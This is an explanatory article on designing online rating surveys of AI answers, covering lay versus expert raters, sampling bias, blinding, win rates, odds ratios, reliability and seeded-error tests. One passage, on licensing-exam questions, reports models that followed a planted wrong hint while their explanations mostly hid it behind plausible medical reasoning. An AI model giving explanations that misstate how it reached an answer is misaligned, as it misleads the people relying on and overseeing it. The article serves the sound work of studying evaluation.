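# Who Should Judge AI Answers: Sampling, Expertise and Blinding in Online Rating Surveys

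## What a survey of AI answers can measure

In a rating survey, people read a question with one or more answers, then score each answer or pick the best one. Researchers run these surveys online to compare chatbots with doctors, teachers and newspaper columnists, or to compare one language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) with another. When a few hundred people from a recruitment website prefer a chatbot's answers to a professional's, journalists tend to shorten the result to a headline claiming that the chatbot is as good as the professional, or better. Scientific American, for example, ran the headline *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*.

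Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health service, and generated a second set of answers with GPT-3, an early and now outdated language model. Four physicians marked each AI answer for accuracy. They rated 56% accurate and 44% inaccurate, though the inaccurate group included answers they merely doubted. In one experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten question-and-answer pairs, without knowing who had written the answers, and said whether each answer was valid. They judged 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the inaccurate AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. The difference between accurate AI answers and doctors' answers was statistically significant, but the difference between inaccurate AI answers and doctors'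 answers was not. NEJM AI, a medical journal, published the work as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025).

A fair summary of those figures would be "People rate AI medical answers at least as highly as doctors' answers", but most readers would misread this as saying that the AI's medical advice was at least as good.

### Three claims that look alike

A set of ratings might support any of these claims:

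1. People like the answer. They would choose it over another, or they find it clear, kind or satisfying.
2. People believe the answer. They take it to be correct, and they might act on it.
3. The answer meets the standards of the field. It is accurate, safe and complete enough by the measure that competent practitioners apply.

Asking readers is the right way to find out whether they like and believe an answer. Their opinion is evidence of whether the answer meets the standards of a field only if they can tell. The 87% figure is good evidence that lay people believe inaccurate medical answers, but it is no evidence that the answers were sound. The inaccuracy is known only because four physicians had checked the answers beforehand.

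Raters can also like an answer without believing it, or believe it without acting on it. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, raters using five-point scales trusted the accurate AI answers more than the doctors' (4.26 against 3.85) and found them more complete and satisfying (4.03 against 3.55). But when the raters imagined themselves as the patient, their stated likelihood of following the advice did not differ significantly between the sources.

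However, raters who are asked separate questions may still answer them all from one overall impression. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, asked online participants to rate chatbot and physician answers to 65 patient questions from a Reddit forum. Each participant scored one answer on quality, empathy, trust, how good it was and how much they would like a doctor to reply that way. The chatbot scored higher on all five scales, by similar margins. Its answers may have been better in all five respects, or the raters may have formed a single impression and repeated it on each scale. We cannot tell which from the scores, and the researchers left correctness to future work. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), in which evaluators judged language-model answers over three rounds, gives some support to the second explanation. The evaluators reduced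 a long list of criteria to a few overall judgements, took length and number of references as signs of quality, and let factual errors through. A "quality" score from lay raters is therefore best read as perceived quality, meaning how good people think an answer is, whether or not it is correct or complete.

Even an answer that passes on all three counts may fail to help anyone. *Study* (Newsmax, 2026) carries a Reuters account of an Oxford-led trial with ten medical scenarios. Three language models on their own identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who relied on a web search or their own experience. Many had given the chatbot incomplete information. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but showing that would require another trial,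 not ratings of finished answers.

### The parts of a rating survey

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, draw on social science to argue that researchers should define a concept before building an instrument to measure it. They say AI researchers often skip this step and leave raters to supply their own definitions. The question "Which answer is better?" leaves "better" undefined. One rater will reward kindness and another accuracy, so the total will mix these standards in proportions nobody chose.

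Once the concept is settled, the survey needs items, each consisting of a question and the answer, or pair of answers, that a rater judges. The choice of questions limits the result as much as the choice of people does. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a public website where visitors see answers from two models side by side and vote for one. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development and AI, and visitors had asked how many r's there are in "strawberry" 205 times. A model can rise in a ranking based on such votes by doing well on questions that a hospital or a school would never ask it.

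A lay rater has no training in the field an answer concerns, while an expert rater has recognised training or practice in it. The same person can therefore be an expert rater for one item and a lay rater for another. For example, a dietitian is an expert rater of a meal plan for someone with Crohn's disease but a lay rater of an answer about inheritance tax.

A survey's instructions determine what raters judge and from whose point of view. Ruben and colleagues told their participants to imagine that they were the patient who had asked the question. This is a sensible way to learn how an answer comes across, but it is poorly suited to checking whether the answer is right, since patients ask because they don't know.

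Raters then respond on a scale, with a yes or no, or by choosing between two answers. Paired choices are quick and avoid the problem of people using a scale differently, but they only rank the answers against each other, and both could be bad. LMArena therefore offers "tie" and "both bad" as options, though people do not always use them. The votes included more than 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting. The two replies to these often barely differed, but Jung and colleagues found that visitors still named a winner 79% of the time.

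The last part is the analysis, which turns single ratings into a result. It has its own vocabulary.

### Win rate, odds ratio, reliability and validity

The win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which raters prefer a given source, and it depends on how the analyst treats ties. In the LMArena data, the answer in position A won 35.8% of votes, the answer in position B won 36.7%, and the two kinds of tie made up the other 27.5%. A's win rate is 35.8% if ties are counted in the total and 49.4% if they are excluded. A published win rate therefore means little unless readers know which rule was used.

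An odds ratio compares two sources on a yes-or-no outcome. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. In the HealthTap study, the odds that a rater called an accurate AI answer valid were 95 to 5, or 19. For the doctors' answers, they were 81 to 19, or about 4.3. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 4.5, where 1 would mean no difference. The accurate AI answers were only 1.17 times as likely to be called valid (95% against 81%), but the odds ratio is easily misread as "four and a half times as likely". When most answers get a yes, an odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of the percentages, so the percentages should always be reported with it.

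Reliability is how far repeated ratings, or different raters, agree. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of physicians and ChatGPT on questions about drug treatment, evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level judged 70 pairs of answers. They agreed almost completely on which answer was better, preferring the physician's in at least 97% of pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.943. On whether an answer contained factually wrong information, alpha was only 0.486, which the paper classes as insufficient. Experts found errors in 55.7% of the chatbot's answers, beginners in 45.7% and advanced evaluators in 32.9%. Because the same raters can agree on which answer is better but disagree on whether it contains errors, a survey needs a reliability figure for each question it asks.

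Validity is how well ratings track the quality they are supposed to measure. If every lay rater approves an answer that contains a dangerous dose, the ratings are perfectly reliable but useless as a guide to safety. Wallach and colleagues describe several ways to check validity. One is to compare the ratings with an already validated measure, such as the physicians' marks in the HealthTap study. Another is to check that the ratings differ from measures of other things. Ruben and colleagues' quality scores do poorly on this second check because they rise and fall with the empathy scores. Validity also has to be checked again for each new use. Lay ratings that track clarity well in maths lessons might track it badly in drug leaflets, and neither result would show whether the ratings track correctness.

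### Where error enters, and why more raters rarely help

Five things commonly go wrong.

- The wrong people answer. LMArena's visitors appear to include many software developers, whose preferences may not be those of hospital patients or schoolchildren.
- Too few people answer. If seven out of ten raters prefer the chatbot, another ten could easily split five to five.
- Some responses are not judgements at all, because a rater clicked through without reading or a program filled in the form. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and kept 1,454, after requiring each to pass an attention question, remember who had supposedly written the answer and summarise the patient's question correctly.
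- Raters know the source, or think they do. In the same study, telling people that a physician had written an answer raised average trust by 0.36 points on the five-point scale, and the rise was the same whether a physician or a chatbot had really written it.
- Raters cannot see the fault. Nothing in a fluent paragraph tells a layman that the dose is ten times too high.

A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for raters who differ from the public. Suppose the public is evenly split between a chatbot and a doctor, but 56% of the people on a survey website favour the chatbot. With 100 raters from that website, the result will be around 56%, give or take 10 points, so a careful reader would leave the question open. With 10,000 raters, the result will still be around 6 points too high, but the margin will be only 1 point, so the same reader could wrongly conclude that the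 public prefers the chatbot.

A large survey can be less accurate than a much smaller one if its sample is unrepresentative. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of vaccinated adults. One recruited through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week, but its estimate for April 2021 was no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of ten people. By May it overstated uptake by 17 percentage points, while a panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, was off by 4.2 points.

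The arithmetic behind this is short. Bradley and colleagues write the error of a survey average as

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

where N is the size of the population, n the number who respond, σ the spread of opinion or behaviour in the population, and ρ the correlation between responding and the thing being measured. In a random sample ρ stays very close to zero, because chance alone decides who responds. Take roughly 255 million American adults and 250,000 responses. The square root comes to about 32, and σ for a yes-or-no question is at most 0.5, so a ρ of about 0.011 is enough to produce an error of 17 points. Nobody would notice a correlation that small by looking at the respondents. The square root vanishes only when nearly the whole population responds, which no survey of AI answers will manage.

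A larger sample doesn't correct for inattention, source labels or faults that raters can't see, because the same problems affect each new rater. If one rater in five clicks at random between two answers, a true preference of 70% has an expected survey result of 66%, whether there are a hundred raters or a million. Ten thousand more lay raters in the HealthTap study would have given a more precise estimate of how often people call inaccurate answers valid, but the inaccuracies would have been just as hard to spot.

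### Whose judgement settles which claim

The practical consequence is to decide on the claim first and recruit the people who are in a position to settle it.

| Claim | Who or what can settle it | A suitable question or test |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation was clear | The people it was written for | "Was anything unclear? What does it tell you to do next?" |
| People prefer this answer | A sample of the population that the claim names, with sources hidden | A choice between two answers, with a tie option |
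| People believe this answer | The same population | "Is this correct? Would you follow it?" |
| The dose is safe | Specialists, or an outside check such as a prescribing reference | "Is there an error here? Which sentence?" |
| The program works | An outside check: run it on test cases | Pass or fail |
| Nothing important is missing | Specialists | "What would you have added?" |
| Advice on a disputed moral question is well reasoned | People trained in the subject, with their disagreements reported | "Is the argument sound? What does it overlook?" |
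| The answer helps people act well | A trial that records what users do | Decisions or outcomes, compared with a control group |

Only users can say whether an explanation was clear to them, and a specialist who finds it clear is a poor judge of that. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experts and ten lay users in nutrition and maths teaching, and asked them to write the criteria by which they would judge AI answers. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted added sugar below 20% of the recommended daily value, and fibre and protein at 10% or more. Lay users wanted a plain list of ingredients, affordable suggestions and language they could follow. Twenty interviews in two fields cannot show how common either pattern is. Still, neither list could replace the other, since a cereal recommendation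 can meet the dietitian's limits without being readable, and vice versa.

Most interesting claims about AI answers combine a claim about readers with a claim about the subject matter. "The chatbot explains medication well," for example, is about both patients and pharmacology, so testing it takes separate questions for two groups. Patients can report whether they understood when to take the tablets, and pharmacists can check the dose and look for missing warnings. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, reports the two kinds of result separately. In many of its studies, raters judged AI answers more complete or helpful than physicians' answers. In several, clinicians separately checked correctness and safety, and found occasional inaccuracies and, in one study, a small number of potentially harmful replies. A survey's write-up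 should also keep the two results separate, because averaging them would let a very clear explanation make up for a wrong dose.

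## Where lay and expert judgements of AI answers differ

Recruiting both lay and expert raters costs more than recruiting one group, and the extra money is well spent only if the two groups would judge differently. They often do. In some studies, lay people and experts read the same texts and had opposite preferences, so "people prefer the AI" was true of only one group. In other studies the two groups agreed, but their agreement is less reassuring if both were judging the same surface features of the texts.

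### Literary prose

The clearest reversal comes from fiction and literary non-fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers compete with language models at imitating 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Almost all the writers held, or were studying for, a master's degree in creative writing from a leading American programme. For each author, a writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content, and wrote up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, received the same brief. This produced 150 pairs of one human and one AI excerpt. For a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, which produced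 another 90 pairs.

The 28 writers then served as trained readers, though none judged their own work. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. No reader knew which excerpt came from a machine. Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair. They first chose the better-written excerpt. In a separate task, readers also saw a passage by the real author and chose the excerpt that better captured the author's style. Readers made 10,920 judgements in total, including 1,440 by trained readers.

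In the table, an odds ratio above 1 favours the AI excerpts. Kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Task | AI text | Readers | Odds ratio for AI | AI win rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better written | Prompted | Trained | 0.13 | about 27% | 0.41 |
| Better written | Prompted | General | 1.82 | about 57% | 0.08 |
| Better written | Fine-tuned | Trained | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
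| Better written | Fine-tuned | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Closer in style | Prompted | Trained | 0.16 | about 29% | 0.58 |
| Closer in style | Prompted | General | 1.06 | about 51% | 0.10 |
| Closer in style | Fine-tuned | Trained | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Closer in style | Fine-tuned | General | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

The win rates for the fine-tuned models are the researchers' own estimates. Those for the prompted models follow from the odds ratios, but the conversion is easy to get wrong. Readers must pick one of two excerpts, so every vote for the AI is also a vote against the human. If the AI wins 58% of the time, the odds of choosing it are 58 to 42, or 1.38, and the odds of choosing the human are 42 to 58, or 0.72. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the first figure by the second, which gives about 1.9. Their odds ratio is therefore the square of the simple odds of choosing one excerpt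 over the other. They report that trained readers had a six- to eightfold preference for the human excerpts over prompted AI. By this reckoning, those readers chose the human excerpt between two and a half and three times as often as the AI one.

A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), gives yet another figure, reporting that experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases. A count of 124 out of 150 pairs would give that percentage, so it probably counts the pairs in which at least two of the three trained readers chose the human excerpt. Taking a majority vote makes a preference look stronger than it is among individual readers.

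On any of these figures, trained readers rejected prompted AI prose that general readers mildly preferred. Fine-tuning the same GPT-4o, at a median cost of $81 per author, led both groups to prefer the AI prose on quality and narrowed the gap between them from about 30 percentage points to 12. A survey that tested only the prompted prose could have wrongly concluded that experts prefer human prose to AI prose in general. The gap between lay and expert readers depends partly on the texts, so a new model or a new way of using an old one can change it.

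Win rates don't show how much readers agreed with one another. General readers had a kappa of 0.08, so one reader's choice was almost no help in predicting another's. Their 57% preference for prompted AI was slight, and it was statistically significant only because there were 2,850 judgements. Trained readers agreed far more, with a kappa of 0.67 on the fine-tuned excerpts. The win rate there was only 58%, which suggests that they often agreed on which text was better, but that the better text was sometimes the machine's and sometimes the writer's.

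To see what the two groups were responding to, the researchers ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted excerpts, trained readers were less likely to choose those with more machine-like scores, while general readers were far less sensitive to the score. Density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of this effect on trained readers, and three measured features of style together accounted for about a quarter, which leaves most of the effect unexplained.

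Chakrabarty and Dhillon found a similar difference in short explanations written by the 28 expert judges and 131 lay judges. Lay judges wrote about flow, organisation and clarity, often saying that an excerpt was "easier to follow", or mentioned its emotional effect without saying what produced it. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

The study's design limits the conclusions it can support. The trained readers came from the same group as the human competitors, so they may have favoured the kind of writing their programmes teach. The human excerpts were also imitations, so no reader compared AI writing with Margaret Atwood's own. And 450 words are too few to show whether a writer can sustain a plot.

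### Medical answers

Medical answers, unlike most fiction, can be factually wrong. In the HealthTap experiment by Shekar and colleagues, lay readers accepted accurate AI answers only a little more often than inaccurate ones, and accepted the inaccurate ones about as readily as doctors' answers.

A current model would make fewer mistakes than GPT-3 did there. But lay readers wouldn't necessarily catch more of the mistakes that remain, because obvious errors may well disappear first as models improve.

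Studies with newer models suggest that even well-informed patients struggle to tell good answers from better ones. *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* had patients rate answers from ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Google Search to 80 common questions about their diseases. Half the patients had lived with their disease for more than about four and a half years, and 85% scored high on a health literacy test. They rated each answer for empathy, comprehensibility, trustworthiness and overall impression without knowing its source. Gemini scored highest overall and Google Search usually lowest, but the differences between the language models were small.

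The patients also disagreed with one another. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), in which 0 means no shared signal and 1 means identical ratings. The ICC was between 0.068 and 0.204 for single ratings and between 0.268 and 0.562 for the average of five patients' ratings. Averaging makes the ratings steadier but no more accurate. The disagreement may partly reflect how similar the answers were, since raters have little to agree about when all the answers are decent. Even so, one patient's view of which chatbot is more trustworthy is a poor guide to what the next patient will think, and an even poorer guide to which chatbot gives sounder advice.

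*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) had ten lay people and five physicians rate the same AI answers, since testing whether lay trust follows medical quality requires ratings from both groups. The study took 30 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, and ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered all of them. All 15 raters judged all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians scored accuracy, completeness, logical consistency, urgency and potential harm, and flagged invented facts. The lay raters scored how easy each answer was to understand, how easy it was to act on and how far they trusted it.

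That division of labour lets the researchers check whether the answers that lay people trust are the ones that physicians find accurate. It cannot show whether lay raters would have found a mistake if asked to look for one. Looking for errors is a different task from rating trust, and people may be better at spotting an error once a question has suggested there could be one.

More expertise can make a rater harsher on human answers as well as AI ones. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians and ChatGPT on drug treatment. Its expert evaluator reported errors in 17.1% of the physicians' answers, three times the beginner's 5.7%. But the advanced evaluator found fewer errors in the chatbot's answers than the beginner did, so more expertise didn't always mean harsher ratings. With so few evaluators, it's hard to tell whether these differences come from training or temperament.

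In the same comparison, the beginner preferred the physicians' answers almost as consistently as the expert did, which is a reason not to assume that lay or junior raters always prefer the AI's answers.

### When therapists and the public agree

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, found that therapists were not much harder to please than the public when judging answers to mental health questions. They took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public website where licensed therapists answer questions, and paired a therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. In late 2024 and early 2025, 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists each rated both answers to three of the questions. The invitation did not mention AI.

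Both the public and the therapists rated the AI answers above those written by other therapists on all five scales: whether the answer was clear, encouraging and respectful, whether it addressed the question, and whether they liked it overall. Only the therapists were also asked whether the answer was professionally acceptable, and they rated all three models higher on that too.

The therapist result is less certain than the public one. Each therapist saw one pair per model, so each comparison rests on about 23 pairs, and many of the differences are no longer statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. But all the differences ran in the same direction, and there is no evidence in the data that therapists preferred the human answers.

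The therapists were much less favourable about the tools than about the answers. Only about a quarter would recommend a language model to patients even for general information about mental health, and 70% said they were extremely unlikely to recommend one for advice like that given in a therapy session. About three quarters of the public would rather take a mental health question to a human therapist, although more than 40% said they were likely to use a language model for such a question.

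The therapists may have rated the answers highly but remained reluctant because they distrust AI for reasons unrelated to the text, or because they want to protect their profession. But the survey also left out much of what therapists worry about. Many gave incorrect or harmful advice as a reason for their reluctance, and the researchers had screened every answer for harmful content before anyone rated it. A therapist could therefore find every AI answer in the survey acceptable and still expect an unscreened one to be dangerous. Therapy also involves asking follow-up questions and taking responsibility for a person over time, which a single reply on a message board doesn't show.

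The therapists' forum posts were probably not their best work either. Wang and colleagues point out that answers on a public forum vary in depth and may fall short of professional standards. The public and the therapists agreed that AI answers came across better than these posts. The therapists also rated professional acceptability, which the public could not have judged. Neither group's ratings show which answers would help a patient more, and the researchers say that an answer with poor ratings might still have more therapeutic value.

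### What raters go by when they cannot check

An omission, such as a missing warning, is even harder for a lay reader to spot than a wrong dose, because nothing in the answer shows that something is missing. Readers can notice it only if they already know what a good answer should contain.

Experts and lay users wrote different criteria for judging AI answers when Szymanski and colleagues interviewed ten of each. Participants wrote their criteria twice, first after reading only the question and then after reading three AI answers to it. On nutrition, the five dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 criteria each on diet safety before seeing the answers and 2.0 after. The five lay users wrote none on safety at either stage. One AI answer on weight loss recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, and a dietitian responded with a criterion that answers should exclude both. Lay users who commented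 on the weight-loss answers asked for a calorie threshold, or for more on which diets help with losing weight and which with building muscle. These requests were reasonable, but the users took it for granted that the advice was sound.

The dietitians also wanted the model to ask questions before giving advice, for instance about a person's dietary history. At the first stage, they wrote 2.6 such criteria each on average, while lay users wrote none. An answer that gives confident advice without asking any questions may seem direct and helpful to a lay reader but incomplete to a dietitian.

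The experts cared about presentation as well as substance. After reading the answers, the dietitians wrote 4.2 criteria each on making the output understandable, more than twice as many as the lay users. The experts took up the lay users' concerns when they saw a reason to, but the lay users did not take up diet safety. Lay users who left safety off their lists might still notice a dangerous recommendation, but raters are unlikely to mark an answer down for a fault they haven't thought of.

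Readers who can't check an answer's content judge it by its length, layout, fluency and confident tone. These signs are of some use in judging human writing, because a person who knows nothing about kidney disease will find it hard to write 300 orderly words about it. They are much less useful for judging a language model's answers, because the model can write that much orderly text on any subject, whether or not the content is right.

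Length is the hardest of these signs to interpret, because longer answers often do contain more. *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* compared an AI answer of about 290 words with a human answer of about 55. Three physiotherapists gave the AI answer a median score of 5 for comprehensiveness and 3 for clinical accuracy, while the human answer scored 2 on both. It was reasonable to rate the longer text as more comprehensive, but a survey built on that pair can't separate a preference for AI answers from a preference for longer ones. The systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* found that AI answers tend to be longer, though physicians' answers were rated at least as useful in some specialised cases, such as questions about autism.

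In the counselling study, the evidence on the other signs is mixed. The AI answers were again much longer than the therapists'. The therapists' answers were easier to read by a standard formula based on word and sentence length, yet both groups of raters called the AI answers clearer, so they weren't judging clarity by short words and sentences. The AI answers also contained more hedging, with phrases such as "possibly" and "it depends", so a tone of certainty can't explain their success. Their more positive language may have mattered more. Neither Wang and colleagues nor the physiotherapy researchers varied any one of these features while holding the content fixed, so their results don't show how much each feature contributed.

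Readers are especially likely to take a worked explanation as a sign of quality, because it seems to let them follow the reasoning. In another part of their study, Afolabi and colleagues gave the three models 100 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and added a hint naming a wrong option. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint, while about half of Claude's did. The other explanations presented medical reasoning for an answer that had probably come from the hint. A physician might still have noticed that the reasoning was medically unsound, but a lay reader could judge only whether it was coherent.

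### Error or taste

In some disagreements between experts and lay people, such as those over a wrong dose, it is right to treat the experts' verdict as the truth and the difference as the lay error rate. A dose can be checked against a prescribing reference, however many people approved of the answer.

When lay and expert readers disagree about prose, it's much less clear that the lay readers have missed something. Suppose a trained reader points out four clichés in an excerpt, and a general reader agrees that they are there but likes the excerpt anyway. The general reader hasn't missed anything. By contrast, a patient who learns that an answer she approved of gives ten times the safe dose will withdraw her approval. A rough test for any gap between the groups is therefore to explain the experts' objections to the lay raters and see whether they still approve. If they no longer do, they had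 missed something by their own standards. If they still do, the two groups want different things.

The trained readers may have agreed more because similar writing programmes taught them the same preferences, so their higher agreement doesn't show that they judge better. Their verdicts were also sensitive to facts outside the text. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred AI excerpts. Some began to question their criteria for good writing, and some came to value the process and intention behind a text rather than its quality. Those are respectable views about literature, but a pharmacist who learned that a machine had calculated a dose might check it again and would have no reason to change her mind about the right dose.

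Taste does not explain every difference in the writing study, however. In the task on style, readers compared the excerpts with a passage by the real author. Trained readers found the human imitations closer than prompted AI and agreed fairly well on this. General readers split almost evenly, with a kappa of only 0.10. Many of them probably couldn't see the difference, since a different taste would be unlikely to produce an even split. When fine-tuning brought the AI text closer to the original, general readers chose it 80% of the time, so they could recognise style but may have needed a bigger difference.

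Medical judgement isn't all verifiable fact. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) finds that, in a large set of physicians' judgements of AI health answers, physicians disagreed with one another in 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two graders. Earlier work on the same data attributed this partly to differing views of what makes a good answer. Some doctors want every possibility listed, while others want the most likely one with a plain instruction. One of Szymanski's dietitians wanted answers to avoid the term "glycemic index", but that is a view about how to teach, and a patient who would like to learn the term isn't wrong.

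An overall quality score for a medical answer usually reflects both the rater's knowledge and the rater's taste. If physicians give an answer an average of 3 out of 5 and patients give it 4, part of the gap may come from an omitted drug interaction that the patients would have cared about had they known, and part from a chatty style that the physicians disliked and the patients enjoyed. The averages don't show how much each contributed. Researchers can find out by asking the experts to name each fault and say how someone could check it. An estimate of lay error should include only the faults that such a check confirms.

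## Testing whether lay raters can judge a set of answers

Before paying for the full survey, researchers can test whether lay raters can judge a set of answers. They show a small group of lay raters some answers with known faults and count how many of the faults the raters find. Few teams can afford to avoid the problem by hiring experts for everything. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), a study of people who manage data labelling, found that choosing annotators was the biggest decision in managing them. Seven participants said limits such as cost and time kept them from using experts regularly.

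The order of the steps matters. Researchers build a reference set, fix a pass mark, run a pilot, score it by type of fault, and only then decide what to use the lay ratings for.

### Building a reference set

A reference set is a collection of items whose faults or correct ranking researchers have established before any lay rater sees them. Seeded errors give the most control. The researcher puts a fault into a sound answer, for instance by multiplying a dose by ten or deleting a warning. *DeepFact* (2026) used this method with PhD-level specialists who were checking research reports written by AI. Researchers altered sentences from the reports and hid them among the claims to check. Some errors concerned sources, such as an invented reference. Others were faults of analysis, such as reversing cause and effect or overgeneralising by dropping a necessary qualifier.

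Language models make seeded errors easy to produce, but someone has to check that they are real. *FLAWS* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to insert errors into scientific papers. Graduate-level researchers judged 53 of Gemini's 59 errors and 57 of GPT-5's 59 to be real. If one seeded error in ten is not real, a rater who never makes a mistake will score only 90%.

Seeded errors may be easier or harder to spot than errors a model makes by itself, so the set needs some of both. Researchers can find the model's own errors by checking its answers against an outside source, such as the text of a law.

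Researchers can use expert agreement to test lay raters on qualities that can't be looked up in a reference book, such as whether an argument is sound or an explanation suits a beginner. Several experts judge the same pairs of answers separately, and the researcher keeps the pairs on which they all choose the same answer. This makes the test easier than the real task because it leaves out the pairs that divided the experts, and lay raters who do well on the test may still do badly on those.

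The set also needs answers with no known fault. Without them, a rater who calls everything faulty would get full marks. Sensitivity is the share of real faults that raters detect, and specificity is the share of faultless cases that they leave unmarked. The design in *EduPanel* (2026) measures both. Twelve experts reviewed an AI judge's scores for teaching videos, including 26 scores that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Another 80 scores, which the researchers had left unchanged and counted as correct, showed how often the experts objected without cause. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

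Lay raters in the test should likewise not know how many faults there are, and they should get the same question and materials as in the main survey. If the survey will ask "Which answer is better?", a test that asks "Where is the error?" will probably overstate their ability. If the survey will supply source documents, the test should too, but some of the faults should be in claims that those documents don't cover. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) notes that crowd workers without specialist knowledge generally judged facts by looking for support in the documents supplied, which covered only part of each answer.

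### Worse answers that look better

If the worse answer in every pair is shorter and clumsier, raters can pass the test by always choosing the longer, smoother one. The worse answer therefore needs to be longer and smoother in some pairs, so that raters who judge only by length and style get those pairs wrong.

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, language errors and factual errors. They edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had failed to follow instructions. The factual errors were often glaring, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The raters were 377 crowd workers from Mechanical Turk and 20 "experts", who held master's degrees but were not specialists in the subjects of the questions.

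Wu and Aji scored each version with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a bigger gap means a higher expected share of wins. Among answers of about 100 words, the crowd rated correct ones at 1091 and those with several major factual errors at 1025. That gap implies the correct answer would win about 59% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. But correct answers of about 50 words scored only 970, so the longer answers with major errors would beat them about 58% of the time. The crowd's preference for length outweighed its slight preference for accuracy. The master's graduates preferred the short correct answers to the longer ones with major errors, at 1029 against 892, though they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

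A simple way to build test pairs is to write four versions of one answer: sound and plain, sound and polished, faulty and plain, and faulty and polished. Suppose raters choose the sound version in 80% of pairs with matching style, but in only 45% of pairs where the sound answer is plain and the faulty one is polished. These raters can detect the fault, but they can't be relied on to do so when the faulty answer is more polished.

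Tone needs the same treatment as length. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer assertively or cautiously. Crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the gap was larger for the assertive answers. However, the cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. Editing one answer by hand takes longer than instructing a model, but it can change the tone without changing the claims.

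### The pass mark and the pilot

Researchers should write down the pass mark before they see any scores, because a team that has budgeted for cheap raters will be tempted to accept a score of 60%. The mark depends on the claim the survey is meant to support. Raters need high sensitivity to dangerous advice if the claim is that a chatbot rarely gives it. They can miss more if the claim is only that one chatbot makes more mistakes than another, provided that they miss the same share of both chatbots' mistakes.

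The plan should also allow for chance. For example, it might require raters to find at least 80% of dangerous errors, with the lower end of the 95% interval above 70%, and to leave at least 80% of sound answers unmarked. Raters who find 17 of 20 dangerous errors have a sensitivity of 85%, but they fail because the interval runs from 64% to 95%. Raters who find 51 of 60 have the same sensitivity, but their interval runs from 74% to 92%, so they pass if they also leave enough sound answers unmarked.

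The pilot should draw raters from the same panel as the main survey and collect the same number of ratings per answer, since a majority of three raters will not perform like a majority of eleven. If nearly everyone misses a fault, the researcher should ask a few raters why, since they may not have known the relevant fact or may have misread the instructions. If the researcher rewrites the instructions, the next group of raters should get new items. Otherwise, the score will partly reflect how well the wording suits the old ones.

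The scores should be broken down by type of fault. If raters catch 95% of grammatical errors but only 20% of missing warnings, their sensitivity is 80% on a set with 80 grammatical errors and 20 missing warnings. The same raters would have a sensitivity of 35% on a set with 20 grammatical errors and 80 missing warnings.

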